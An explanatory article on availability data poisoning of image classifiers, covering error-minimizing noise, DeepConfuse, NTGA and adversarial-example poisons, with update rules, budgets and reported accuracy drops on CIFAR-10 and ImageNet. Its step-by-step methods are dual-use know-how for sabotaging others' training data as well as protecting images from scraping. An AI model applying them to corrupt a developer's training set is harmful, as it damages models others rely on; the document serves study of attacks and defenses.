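# Availability data poisoning: how planted shortcuts in training images make models fail on clean data

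## What is an availability poison?

An availability poison is a small change to the images in a training set that makes a model trained on them perform badly on ordinary images. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice, and the images keep their correct labels. In a well-known demonstration, *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained an image-recognition network called ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It classified 94.77% of new photographs correctly. They then trained a fresh copy of the network on the same photographs with a faint pattern added to each one. Its accuracy on new, unaltered photographs was 19.93%, or 16.42% with another form of the pattern, compared with 10% for random guessing.

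The altered photographs still show correctly labeled cats, ships and trucks, and a person could easily learn the categories from them. The network also appears to learn the categories, since it fits the altered training images almost perfectly, and its failure shows up only when it is tested on unaltered images.

### Training and testing an image classifier

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of equal size. ResNet-18 is a neural network with 18 layers and about 11 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Researchers in this field often use it because it trains quickly, and it is small by current standards.

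In supervised training, the network takes an image and outputs a probability for each class. A loss function measures the mismatch between these probabilities and the correct label as a single number, which is near zero when the correct class gets a high probability. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. Training repeats this step tens of thousands of times on small batches of images. The network can lower the loss by using any pixel pattern that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to the object in the image.

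Researchers test the trained network on images it has not seen. They usually get these by splitting one collection at random, so the training and test images come from the same distribution, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A good test score then means that the network's rule works on new images of the same kind. With an availability poison, the two sets no longer come from the same distribution, because the training images carry a pattern that ordinary images lack. Researchers usually measure the damage by clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

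### What the poisoner can change

A poisoner alters images and releases them, and a trainer later collects them and trains a model on them. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, assume that the poisoner does not know the trainer's network, its starting weights or its training routine. Huang and colleagues add that after release the poisoner can neither revise the images nor interfere with training, while the trainer can process the images in any way. In the standard experiment, the poisoner alters every image in the training set.

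The perturbation, written δ, is the difference between the altered image and the original, and a budget limits its size. Computers commonly store each pixel as three colour values (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. The most common budget, 8/255, lets the poisoner move each value up or down by at most 8. This is an L∞ bound, which limits the largest single change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the poisoner may use the full allowance on all of them. An L2 budget instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the poisoner can change a few pixels strongly or many pixels weakly. Some poisons alter only one pixel per image, but by a large amount. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) lists this one-pixel method among the known ways to lower a model's accuracy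 on clean data.

Researchers differ on how small a change must be to count as invisible. Huang and colleagues treat 8/255 as imperceptible, citing earlier research on image perturbations, while Fowl and colleagues use the same budget but describe half of it, 4/255, as "almost imperceptible". The size of the change does not explain the harm. When Fowl and colleagues added random noise within the 8/255 budget to the training images, a ResNet-18 still reached 90.52% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.56% after ordinary training. Perturbations designed to poison the data, within the same budget, reduced accuracy to 6.25%, which is worse than random guessing.

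The poisoner does not change the labels, so security researchers call this clean-label poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, considers this setting realistic in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because attackers often cannot control the labels. For example, an attacker can submit a malicious file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus tools determine its label. Because the labels are correct, a trainer who checks them against the images will also find nothing wrong.

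Perturbations come in two forms. A class-wise perturbation turns an image x with label y into x + δ_y. All cats share one pattern and all ships another, so CIFAR-10 needs ten patterns. A sample-wise perturbation turns the i-th image x_i into x_i + δ_i, with a separate pattern for each of the 50,000 images. (The 16.42% in the opening example came from class-wise perturbations and the 19.93% from sample-wise ones.) Class-wise patterns take less work to produce, and the poisoner can add them to new images of the same class later, but they are easier to expose. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that if one original leaks, the trainer can recover the shared pattern and remove it from every image in that class.

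### The two-level objective

The poisoner wants the trainer's own success at training to produce a bad model. Fowl and colleagues write this as one optimization problem inside another, which in slightly simplified notation is:

```
choose δ to maximize     E [ L( F(x; θ(δ)), y ) ]          over clean images x with labels y

where θ(δ) minimizes     Σ_i L( F(x_i + δ_i; θ), y_i )     over the altered training images
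```

F is the network, θ stands for its weights, L is the loss and E is an average. In the lower line, the trainer finds the weights that best fit the altered images. In the upper line, the poisoner chooses perturbations within the budget so that the resulting weights do as badly as possible on clean images. The poisoner can influence the weights only through the data.

Solving this exactly is infeasible for neural networks. To improve δ by gradient steps, the poisoner has to know how a small change to one pixel of one training image would alter the finished network's loss on clean images. That pixel affects the first weight update that uses its image, and the changed weights then affect every later update. Computing the exact derivative requires working back through all these updates, a technique known as unrolling. In the experiments of Dang and colleagues, who trained on CIFAR-10 for 200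 passes in batches of 128 images, there would be about 78,000 updates, and the poisoner would need to store or recompute the network's state at each one. This would produce only one gradient step on δ, and the poisoner would have to repeat both the training run and the derivative calculation for the next.

The poisoner also does not know which network the trainer will use, so they have to work with a surrogate model, a stand-in that they train themselves. Practical methods replace the two-level objective with one that takes less computation on the surrogate. One of the best-known replacements chooses perturbations that make the training loss as low as possible, which looks like the opposite of sabotage.

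### Earlier poisons and neighbouring attacks

The word "availability" comes from computer security, where an attack on availability stops a system from serving its legitimate users. According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, fed misleading network traffic to a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classified such attacks in a general scheme and gave a "rogue filter" as its example of an availability attack through training data. The attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, and the filter trains on it, learns to associate those words with spam, and then blocks legitimate mail. In that scheme an availability attack mainly causes false alarms, but the term has since widened to cover a general loss of accuracy.

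*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) studies a model for which the two-level problem is tractable. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends on a limited number of training points, and its best solution shifts smoothly when one of those points moves. The attacker can therefore calculate how moving a point would change the trained model without unrolling the training run. Biggio and colleagues took an image of a handwritten digit, gave it the wrong label and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the model's error on separate data. In their example runs, adding this one image to a training set of 100 raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Their attacker could insert a mislabelled image and change it freely, neither of which is possible in the clean-label setting. Fowl and colleagues recount that the approach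 worked poorly when later researchers applied it to deep networks by approximating the training run with a few descent steps.

Barreno and colleagues also remarked that if an attacker had arbitrary control over all of the training data, it would be hard to see how a model could learn anything useful. Modern availability poisons alter all of the data in most experiments, but their success is not trivial, because the control is far from arbitrary. Each image keeps its true label, stays within a few steps of the original in every colour value, and still contains the information a person would use to recognize the object.

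Two other kinds of poisoning have different aims. Targeted poisoning makes a model misclassify a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance, and leaves its other predictions mostly unchanged. A backdoor makes the model fail only when an input contains a trigger. In an early version from 2017, described by NIST, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The network learns to associate the patch with that class, so the attacker can later force that prediction by adding the patch to a new image. A backdoor attacker therefore has to alter both the training data and the images given to the finished model, whereas an availability poisoner alters only the training data and makes the model fail on ordinary, unaltered test images.

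The difference affects how easily a trainer notices the poisoning. A model with a backdoor scores normally on ordinary images, whereas availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics, according to NIST. But the trainer has to measure performance on clean data, because held-out images from the same altered collection may carry the same pattern and give the model a high score.

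### Sabotage and protection

A saboteur could use an availability poison to ruin a competitor's model if the altered images got into the competitor's training set. NIST notes that even an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. But the method is of limited use for sabotage because a trainer who sees accuracy collapse can discard the data.

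People who want to keep their images out of other people's models don't mind if the data is discarded, and most recent research is aimed at this use. An image altered for this purpose is called an "unlearnable example". Huang and colleagues imagine a person who alters a selfie before posting it, so that it still works as a profile picture but is useless for training. Yu and colleagues cite a company that collected more than three billion face images without consent to build commercial face-recognition models. Fowl and colleagues suggest that social media companies could also alter users' pictures before publishing them, which would protect privacy and preserve the companies' competitive advantage in data.

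Legal disputes over scraping have increased interest in availability poisons. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point to the lawsuits that artists and the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI in 2023, and to European Union rules that require developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content. They argue that litigation and regulation respond after misuse, while an image owner can act only before release. The protection may not last, because a trainer who suspects a poison can often recover much of the lost accuracy.

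Because of these two uses, the terminology is inconsistent. Huang and colleagues call the party who alters the images the "defender". Fowl and colleagues call the same party the poisoner or attacker, and the trainer the "victim". Zhang and colleagues use "protector" and "adversary", and acknowledge that this inverts the classical usage. Dang and colleagues call the perturbations "protections" and the trainer's countermeasures mostly "attacks", but sometimes "defenses". "Poisoner" and "trainer" are neutral terms that describe what each party does. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists availability attacks, perturbative availability poisons, generalization attacks and delusive attacks as other terms for unlearnable examples.

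### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Networks also learn misleading patterns from unpoisoned data. Geirhos and colleagues define a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on data resembling the training set and fails when conditions change. In their best-known example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can label many cows correctly by detecting grass.

The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who gave photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "beach" and "water" and no animal. These few photographs only illustrate the problem. The paper measured it using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. A network trained on pictures from some locations misclassified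 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from new locations. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these error rates to about 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double, so the background is unlikely to be the whole cause.

Geirhos and colleagues isolated the effect with drawings of stars and moons. In their training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network trained on these images did well on new ones with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched the shapes. It had learned to use location, and the training data gave it no reason to use shape instead, since both rules fitted equally well.

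Yu and colleagues proposed that availability poisons work in the same way, but with a pattern planted deliberately. These planted shortcuts are much fainter than a field of grass, and they lie on top of the object instead of around it. They can also match the label more closely. Some cows stand on beaches, but a poisoner who uses class-wise perturbations can add the same pattern to every cow image in the training set and to no other images.

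## How can noise that makes training easier ruin the model?

Early poisons for deep networks approximated the two-level objective directly and were optimized to raise the trained network's loss on clean images. In 2021, Huang and colleagues introduced error-minimizing noise, which is optimized only to make the altered training images as easy as possible to fit. The network's failure on clean images is a side effect.

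### A generator trained against a surrogate

*Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) proposed a method now known as DeepConfuse. It trains a second network, the generator, which takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it, instead of optimizing 50,000 perturbations separately. The generator's last layer computes ε·tanh(z) for each colour value, where ε is the budget. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no colour value can change by more than ε.

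The obvious way to train the generator is to alternate. The surrogate takes a step that lowers its loss on perturbed images, and the generator then takes a step that raises the surrogate's loss on clean images. Feng and colleagues found that neither network converged under this scheme, so they separated the work into two passes and repeated the pair 500 times:

1. The surrogate starts from new random weights and trains on perturbed images while the generator stays fixed. The program stores the surrogate's weights and the batch of images at every step.
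2. The program returns to each stored step and recomputes the weight update from the perturbed batch. It measures the loss of the updated weights on clean images, then adjusts the generator slightly to raise that loss.

The updated weights depend on the generator through the perturbed batch, so the derivative only has to pass through one training step, instead of the tens of thousands in exact unrolling. This approximation ignores how a perturbation affects all later steps. Storing every step also takes a lot of memory, so Feng and colleagues offer a variant that updates a copy of the generator while the surrogate trains.

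On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, the method lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy on clean test images from 77.28% to 28.77%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a much larger budget of 0.3 (on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1) lowered accuracy from 99.32% to 0.25%. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so the network must have systematically linked clean digits to wrong labels. In a variant that let Feng and colleagues choose the wrong labels, they tried to shift every digit to the next class, and the network gave the intended wrong answer for 79.7% of test digits.

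They also tested what the network had learned by showing it the perturbations without the images. It gave the label of the missing image 72.98% of the time for CIFAR-10 test images and 95.15% of the time for MNIST. The network had learned to predict labels from the perturbations, although the objective doesn't explicitly require perturbations that reveal the label.

### Replacing the training run with a formula

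Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, avoided the training run altogether. Their method, NTGA, uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two images. To compute the score, one takes the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights for each image, multiplies the two gradients entry by entry, and adds up the results. A high score means a training step on one image would also change the output for the other.

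In an ordinary network these scores change as the weights change. In a network with infinitely wide layers they stay constant during training, and a formula then gives the average prediction of such networks after any training time t:

```
prediction(t) = K_VD · K_DD⁻¹ · ( I − e^(−η·K_DD·t) ) · Y
```

K_DD contains the similarity between every pair of altered training images, and K_VD contains the similarity between each clean validation image and each altered training image. Y contains the training labels, η is the learning rate and I is the identity matrix. At t = 0 the exponential term equals I, so the bracket and the prediction are both zero. As t grows, the exponential shrinks and the prediction approaches K_VD · K_DD⁻¹ · Y, a combination of the training labels with weights determined by the similarities.

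The formula contains no network weights, so the poisoner can calculate directly how changing one training pixel would affect the predictions on clean images. Yuan and Wu set aside 15% of the training images as a clean validation set. In each round, they compute the two kernel matrices, the predictions, and then the gradient of the validation loss with respect to every training pixel. They move each pixel a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, bringing it back within the budget if necessary, and ten rounds of this are enough.

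K_DD has a row and a column for every training image, so it takes a lot of computation to invert. Yuan and Wu therefore divided CIFAR-10 into blocks of up to 4,000 images and solved each block separately. This took about five hours, compared with five to seven days for DeepConfuse. Larger blocks did more damage. When each image formed its own block, a ResNet-18 still reached 89.78% on clean images, against 91.92% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 80.34% with blocks of 100, 49.61% with blocks of 1,000 and 39.68% with blocks of 4,000. The weak effect of single-image blocks fits the idea of a planted shortcut, because a pattern can predict a label only if something about it recurs across images.

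The poisoner must also choose t, the training time at which the damage should appear. With a kernel for convolutional networks and t = 8, NTGA lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 33.29%, compared with 41.10% for DeepConfuse. With t set to infinity, accuracy was 81.45%. Yuan and Wu explain that trainers usually stop long before that point. They also found that small values of t give simpler patterns, which networks tend to learn first.

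NTGA's advantage over DeepConfuse did not hold in a later comparison. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on several poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 55.32% with NTGA, 40.21% with DeepConfuse and 30.76% with error-minimizing noise. They warn that such rankings depend heavily on the dataset and the network.

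### Minimizing the training loss

Huang and colleagues replaced the two-level objective with a simpler one:

```
minimize over θ     E [ minimum over δ of  L( F(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

with every value of δ between −ε and +ε
```

Here θ stands for the surrogate's weights. The surrogate and the noise both lower the same loss on the same altered images, so the poisoner can update them in turn without differentiating through training. The loss on clean images does not appear anywhere. For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, the procedure runs as follows:

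1. Train a randomly initialized ResNet-18 for ten steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the network fixed and update the noise on every image 20 times, using the rule below.
3. Measure the network's error rate on the noisy images. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise return to the first step.

```
δ  ←  clip( δ − α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels),  −ε,  +ε )
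```

The step size α is one tenth of the budget. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each colour value, so every value moves by the same amount. Clipping reduces any change that exceeds the budget to the maximum allowed.

Huang and colleagues write that the surrogate should train only briefly between noise updates, probably because longer training would let it fit the images without the noise, leaving little loss for the noise to remove. They trained it for 20 steps between updates on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 100 steps on a small version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

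Class-wise noise uses the same rule but keeps one pattern per class. The program adds the cat pattern to a cat image, changes the pattern by one step, and uses the updated pattern on the next cat. Changes that lower the loss for most cats accumulate, while changes that help only a few tend to cancel out. Huang and colleagues take one step per image because 20 steps could fit the pattern too closely to a single image. They needed 20% of the training images to make the patterns, and they stopped at an error rate of 10%. Making class-wise noise took about a tenth as long as training a model normally, and making sample-wise noise took about 60% as long.

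### A single update by hand

In a simplified example, an image has only three colour values, x = (120, 200, 40), and a surrogate distinguishes two classes. Its score for the correct class is s = 0.05·x₁ − 0.03·x₂ + 0.02·x₃. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), so a higher score gives a lower loss. The budget is 8 and the step size is 0.8.

```
score before       6 − 6 + 0.8 = 0.8           loss 0.371
gradient           (−0.016, +0.009, −0.006)
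signs              (−, +, −)
noise              (+0.8, −0.8, +0.8)
altered image      (120.8, 199.2, 40.8)
score after        0.88                        loss 0.347
```

Subtracting the signs raises the first and third values and lowers the second. If the surrogate stays fixed, ten such steps bring the loss to 0.184 and the noise to (+8, −8, +8), where clipping stops it.

Changing only three values cannot lower the loss much further, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Even if the surrogate's weights had an average size of only 0.001, far smaller than in this example, changing every value by the full budget of 8 would raise the score by 8 × 3,072 × 0.001, or about 25, and the loss would be almost zero. Many tiny changes that all raise the score can therefore outweigh the visible content of the image.

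### Why easy examples teach so little

Error-minimizing noise is based on the idea that a network cannot learn much from an example it already gets right. With the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives to that class. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient goes from −0.5 to −0.01, and the example changes the weights about 50 times less. Yu and colleagues note that once the loss reaches zero, there is nothing left to backpropagate. With a smaller gradient, the network learns less from everything in the image, including the shape of the object.

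This explanation is incomplete because the noise lowers the loss of the poisoner's surrogate, but the trainer starts with a new network. With ten classes, a new network typically gives each class a probability of around 10%, whether or not the noise is present, so the loss is about ln 10, or 2.3, and the gradients are large. The network first has to learn to respond to the noise. If it learns this quickly, the loss falls and the gradients shrink before it has learned much about the objects.

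Huang and colleagues explain the effect of class-wise noise more directly. The shared pattern predicts the label on its own, so learning it lowers the training error. To confirm that the network uses the pattern, they added the noise of a wrong class to clean test images. When at least 80% of the training images carried class-wise noise, the network assigned roughly three quarters of these test images to the class of the added noise.

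Huang and colleagues saw no explicit link between sample-wise noise and the label, as there is with class-wise noise, so they attributed its effect to low training loss instead. Yu and colleagues later found that even a simple linear classifier can sort sample-wise perturbations by class. Both kinds of noise therefore let the network lower its loss without recognizing the object, which is how they can make training easier yet ruin the model.

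### Random, error-maximizing and error-minimizing noise

Huang and colleagues compared their noise with random noise and error-maximizing noise on CIFAR-10, all within the 8/255 budget. Error-maximizing noise reverses the sign of the update to raise the loss of an already trained ResNet-18. They made each kind of noise in both forms and trained a new ResNet-18 on the altered images.

When the noise was sample-wise, only the error-minimizing kind stopped the network from learning well; random and error-maximizing noise did not. Fowl and colleagues later made strong poisons by raising the loss of a trained network, so this result does not rule out error-maximizing noise. When the noise was class-wise, all three kinds did serious damage. Random class-wise noise is just one arbitrary pattern per class, with no optimization, yet it ruined the network after about 15 passes through the training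 data. Its effect cannot come from low-loss examples, so the link between pattern and label must be enough to cause harm.

Optimizing the noise made the damage appear earlier in training. With random class-wise noise, a trainer could stop at about the fifteenth pass through the data and keep a useful network. With error-maximizing class-wise noise, the best accuracy at any point in training was about 50%. Error-minimizing noise brought accuracy below 23% in both its class-wise and sample-wise forms, and it remained effective throughout training.

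### Results across datasets and networks

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on SVHN (photographed house-number digits), CIFAR-100, and the first 100 classes of ImageNet. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images after training on either unaltered or altered images.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Sample-wise noise: unaltered → altered | Class-wise noise: unaltered → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
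| SVHN | 10% | 96.02% → 8.22% | 95.98% → 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
| ImageNet subset | 1% | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

The two ImageNet columns are not directly comparable because Huang and colleagues, to save time, used only a fifth of the training images for the sample-wise experiment. This explains its lower starting accuracy. On ImageNet, they also let the noise change each pixel value by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit.

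Class-wise noise brought accuracy closer to random guessing than sample-wise noise did on every dataset except SVHN, where both reduced it to that level. With sample-wise noise on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 14.81%, almost 15 times the rate of random guessing, so the network had still learned something about the objects.

The noise also worked on networks other than the surrogate. Huang and colleagues generated all of it with ResNet-18, then trained three other networks on the altered CIFAR-10 images. With sample-wise noise, accuracy was 18.89% for the larger ResNet-50, 20.25% for DenseNet-121, and 29.00% for VGG-11, an older design. With class-wise noise, the three scored between 13.45% and 16.93%. Sample-wise noise affected VGG-11 least on three of the four datasets, and its accuracy on SVHN was 35.91%.

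The noise can work even when it covers only part of the image. A class-wise patch of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, lowered accuracy to 19.19% even when its position varied randomly between images, but with a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, accuracy was 87.23%. A class can also have more than one pattern. When Huang and colleagues made two sets of class-wise noise and gave each image a pattern from one set at random, accuracy was 25.41%.

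All these results come from training sets in which every image carried the noise. The effect largely disappears when a trainer also has a moderate number of clean images.

### Moving noise to other images

Owners who want to protect their photographs may not have a full dataset to compute the noise from. Huang and colleagues therefore made class-wise noise on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and added it to CIFAR-10. They matched the classes by appearance, so CIFAR-10's airplanes received the noise made for airliners, its birds the noise for hummingbirds, its horses the noise for zebras and its deer the noise for oxen. ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 trained on the altered images all fell to around 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing. The models learned some useful features during the first pass through the data and then lost them.

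Sample-wise noise is harder to transfer because each pattern is made for a particular image. Huang and colleagues tested a more limited kind of transfer. They made sample-wise noise for the ships in CIFAR-10, then added the altered ships to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. A network trained on the combined set recognized up to 60% of clean ships early in training but failed to recognize them at the end. The noise had been computed alongside nine other classes and still worked alongside a hundred different ones, but it was applied to the same ship images it was made for.

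*Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) considers giving each image in a new dataset a perturbation taken from a pool made for another dataset. It also reports that noise made for labelled training loses almost all its effect under unsupervised training, which does not rely on labels. *MUGEN* (2026), a paper on poisoning graph data, summarizes the proposed remedy as adding a term to the poisoner's objective that makes the perturbations of different classes easier to tell apart.

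### Generators for images not yet seen

A generator can also protect new images, perturbing each one in a single calculation. DeepConfuse already had a generator, but Liu, Wang and Gao (2024) point out in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* that its training is slow and not guaranteed to converge, and that how well it works on unseen images was left open. They describe the two-level problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the poisoner, as leader, commits to a generator, and the trainer, as follower, then finds the weights that best fit the perturbed images.

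Liu and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium when the network's weights lie in a bounded range and the losses are continuous. A best generator therefore exists under these conditions, but a gradient method may not find it for a deep network.

They also changed what the poisoner maximizes. The usual classification loss has no upper limit, so maximizing it on clean images has no natural stopping point and can produce exploding gradients. They replaced it with the logarithm of the lowest probability that the network gives to any wrong class. This value is highest when the network gives the correct class zero probability and all the wrong classes equal probability. With ten classes, the maximum is ln(1/9), about −2.2. A generator trained this way on a fairly small share of the data still worked on the rest, so an owner could use it on new photographs without repeating the optimization.

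Later generators aim to work beyond the dataset on which they trained. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *One for All*, address perturbations that work only on one dataset or only when the trainer uses the expected labels, and build a universal generator with the help of models that relate images to text. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*, return to error-minimizing noise and train a generator to lower a surrogate's loss. They make two additions to weaken the tie between the noise and its source images:

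- During training, a further component changes the images to imitate unfamiliar kinds of data. The generator's noise has to lower the loss on both the original and the changed versions.
- One encoder turns each perturbation into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each class label. An extra loss term pulls a perturbation's list towards the list for its own label and away from the others.

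The label term links each perturbation directly to the class, a link Huang and colleagues had seen only in class-wise noise. The generator therefore depends less on what the image shows. Li and colleagues tested the generator on images in other visual styles, on classes absent from its training data, at other resolutions and on other network architectures. Accuracy fell to random guessing both on the original dataset and on datasets with different classes. They also report that the noise withstands several countermeasures. However, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 survey lists the method as "non-adaptive", a label it does not give to methods built to resist image transformations or changes in training.

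Other recent work extends noise generators to images with more than one label. A photograph may help train a model for several tasks, and noise tied to one set of labels may not interfere with the others. *MUGEN* describes MTL-UE, a method that gives the generator all of an image's labels at once, including labels for individual parts of the image.

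## Why do adversarial examples also work as poisons?

Error-minimizing noise lowers a model's loss on the training images, but noise that raises the loss can do even more damage. An adversarial example is an image with a small perturbation that makes a trained model misclassify it. Researchers first studied these images as attacks on trained models, but Fowl and colleagues put them into a training set with their original, correct labels. A ResNet-18 trained on this set had only 6.25% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

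A network learns a lot from adversarial examples, but much of what it learns is wrong. It should learn a lot because these examples have a high loss on the surrogate, and high-loss examples produce large gradients. The harm they do is therefore hard to explain if noise works by leaving the network little to learn.

### Attacking a fixed surrogate

Fowl and colleagues train a surrogate on clean images and then freeze its weights, written θ*. They perturb each image x_i in one of two ways:

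```
untargeted        maximize over δ_i    L( F(x_i + δ_i; θ*), y_i )

class-targeted    minimize over δ_i    L( F(x_i + δ_i; θ*), g(y_i) )

with every value of δ_i between −ε and +ε
```

The untargeted form pushes an image away from its correct label y_i, towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. In the class-targeted form, a fixed permutation g maps each class to a different class. If g maps dog to cat, the perturbation makes the surrogate classify every dog image as a cat, but the image keeps the label "dog" in the released training set.

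Both forms use 250 gradient steps with clipping, much like the updates for error-minimizing noise. The surrogate never changes, so the poisoner can perturb each image separately and process new photographs as they arrive. Tao, Feng and colleagues independently tested a class-targeted attack of the same kind in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021). Training the surrogate and perturbing CIFAR-10 took them 38.5 minutes, compared with more than five days for DeepConfuse.

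The choice between the two forms matters most on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Fowl and colleagues report that the untargeted form lowered clean accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while the class-targeted form lowered it to 1.45%. This is probably because ImageNet contains many similar classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds. An untargeted perturbation can turn one breed into another, and a network that learns from it may still pick up features that help it recognize dogs. Untargeted perturbations may also move two images of the same breed towards different classes, leaving the network no consistent pattern to learn. The class-targeted form avoids this inconsistency because its permutation gives every image of a class the same wrong target.

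### Fragile features

To explain why these perturbations teach a network anything, Fowl and colleagues build on earlier work about what adversarial examples contain. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and with f scaled to average zero, their definitions are roughly:

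```
useful             E[ y · f(x) ]  >  0

robustly useful    E[ lowest value of y · f(x + δ) within the budget ]  >  0
```

A useful feature tends to match the label, and it is robust if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget. The outline of a dog's ears would probably survive a change of a few brightness levels, but a faint texture might not. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature "non-robust" if it is useful on ordinary images but a small perturbation can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label. These features are real patterns in the data, and ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for using them.

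The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether a network could learn from fragile features alone. The researchers chose a wrong class for each CIFAR-10 image, perturbed the image until a trained network predicted that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled throughout. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of clean test images correctly.

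Accuracy was 43.7% when a fixed permutation determined the wrong classes. This is a harder test because the visible shapes are consistently misleading. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns the shape of dogs will classify dogs in clean images as cats. Accuracy was still far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the fragile features must have outweighed the shapes in many images.

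Later work supports this account with proofs for simple networks. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a network with one hidden layer, trained on examples all at right angles to one another. They showed that even perturbations of a few pixels can contain enough class features for the network to generalize. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* drops the restriction on the data but assumes very wide networks.

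The poisoner also needs the trainer's network to respond to the same features as the surrogate. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it often will, because different networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar fragile features. They trained five network designs on images that had been perturbed against a ResNet-50 and relabelled by the permutation. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones most often misled by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

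### From a poisoned dog to a misclassified cat

Fowl and colleagues use the same kind of image as Ilyas and colleagues but keep the original label. Suppose the permutation sends dog to cat and horse to dog. The poisoner takes a photograph of a dog, adds fragile cat features until the surrogate classifies it as a cat, and releases it with the label "dog".

In these training images, both the visible dog and the fragile cat features predict the label "dog". Using the cat features lowers the loss, so the network learns to treat them as evidence for "dog". It likewise learns from the horse photographs that fragile dog features mean "horse".

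A clean photograph of a cat naturally contains the fragile cat features, which the network has learned to use as evidence for "dog". The cat's shape may still be evidence for "cat", but if the fragile features have more influence, the network classifies the photograph as "dog". For the same reason, it classifies a clean photograph of a dog as "horse".

Adversarial poisons can push accuracy below the level of guessing because they teach the network to link features found in clean images to the wrong classes, which makes its errors systematic. If the network instead relies on a pattern that clean images lack, its accuracy falls only to about chance. On CIFAR-10, adversarial poisons brought accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 1.45%, which was still above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

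Tao and colleagues describe the effect in a model simple enough to work out by hand. Each example belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1. One robust feature has an average value of y, and d fragile features each have an average of η·y, where η is a small number. Every feature also has independent random noise with standard deviation σ. The poisoner can shift any feature by 2η, which is enough to change a fragile feature's average from η·y to −η·y.

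The best classifier for the altered data weights each feature by its average there, so the robust feature gets a weight of 1 and each fragile feature a weight of −η. With η = 0.01, σ = 1 and 30,000 fragile features, its average score on a clean example of class +1 is:

```
robust feature           1 × 1                       =   1
fragile features         30,000 × (−0.01) × 0.01     =  −3
total                                                =  −2
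```

A negative score means class −1, so the classifier usually gets the example wrong. Each fragile feature has little effect on its own, but together they outweigh the robust one. The score has a standard deviation of 2, so it is positive, and the answer correct, only 15.9% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best classifier for unaltered data would be right 97.7% of the time.

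### Testing the explanation

If this explanation is right, the newly trained network's errors on clean images should follow from the surrogate's errors on poisoned ones. Fowl and colleagues compared the two sets of errors and found that they corresponded. Where the surrogate mistook poisoned dogs for cats, the new network tended to mistake clean cats for dogs.

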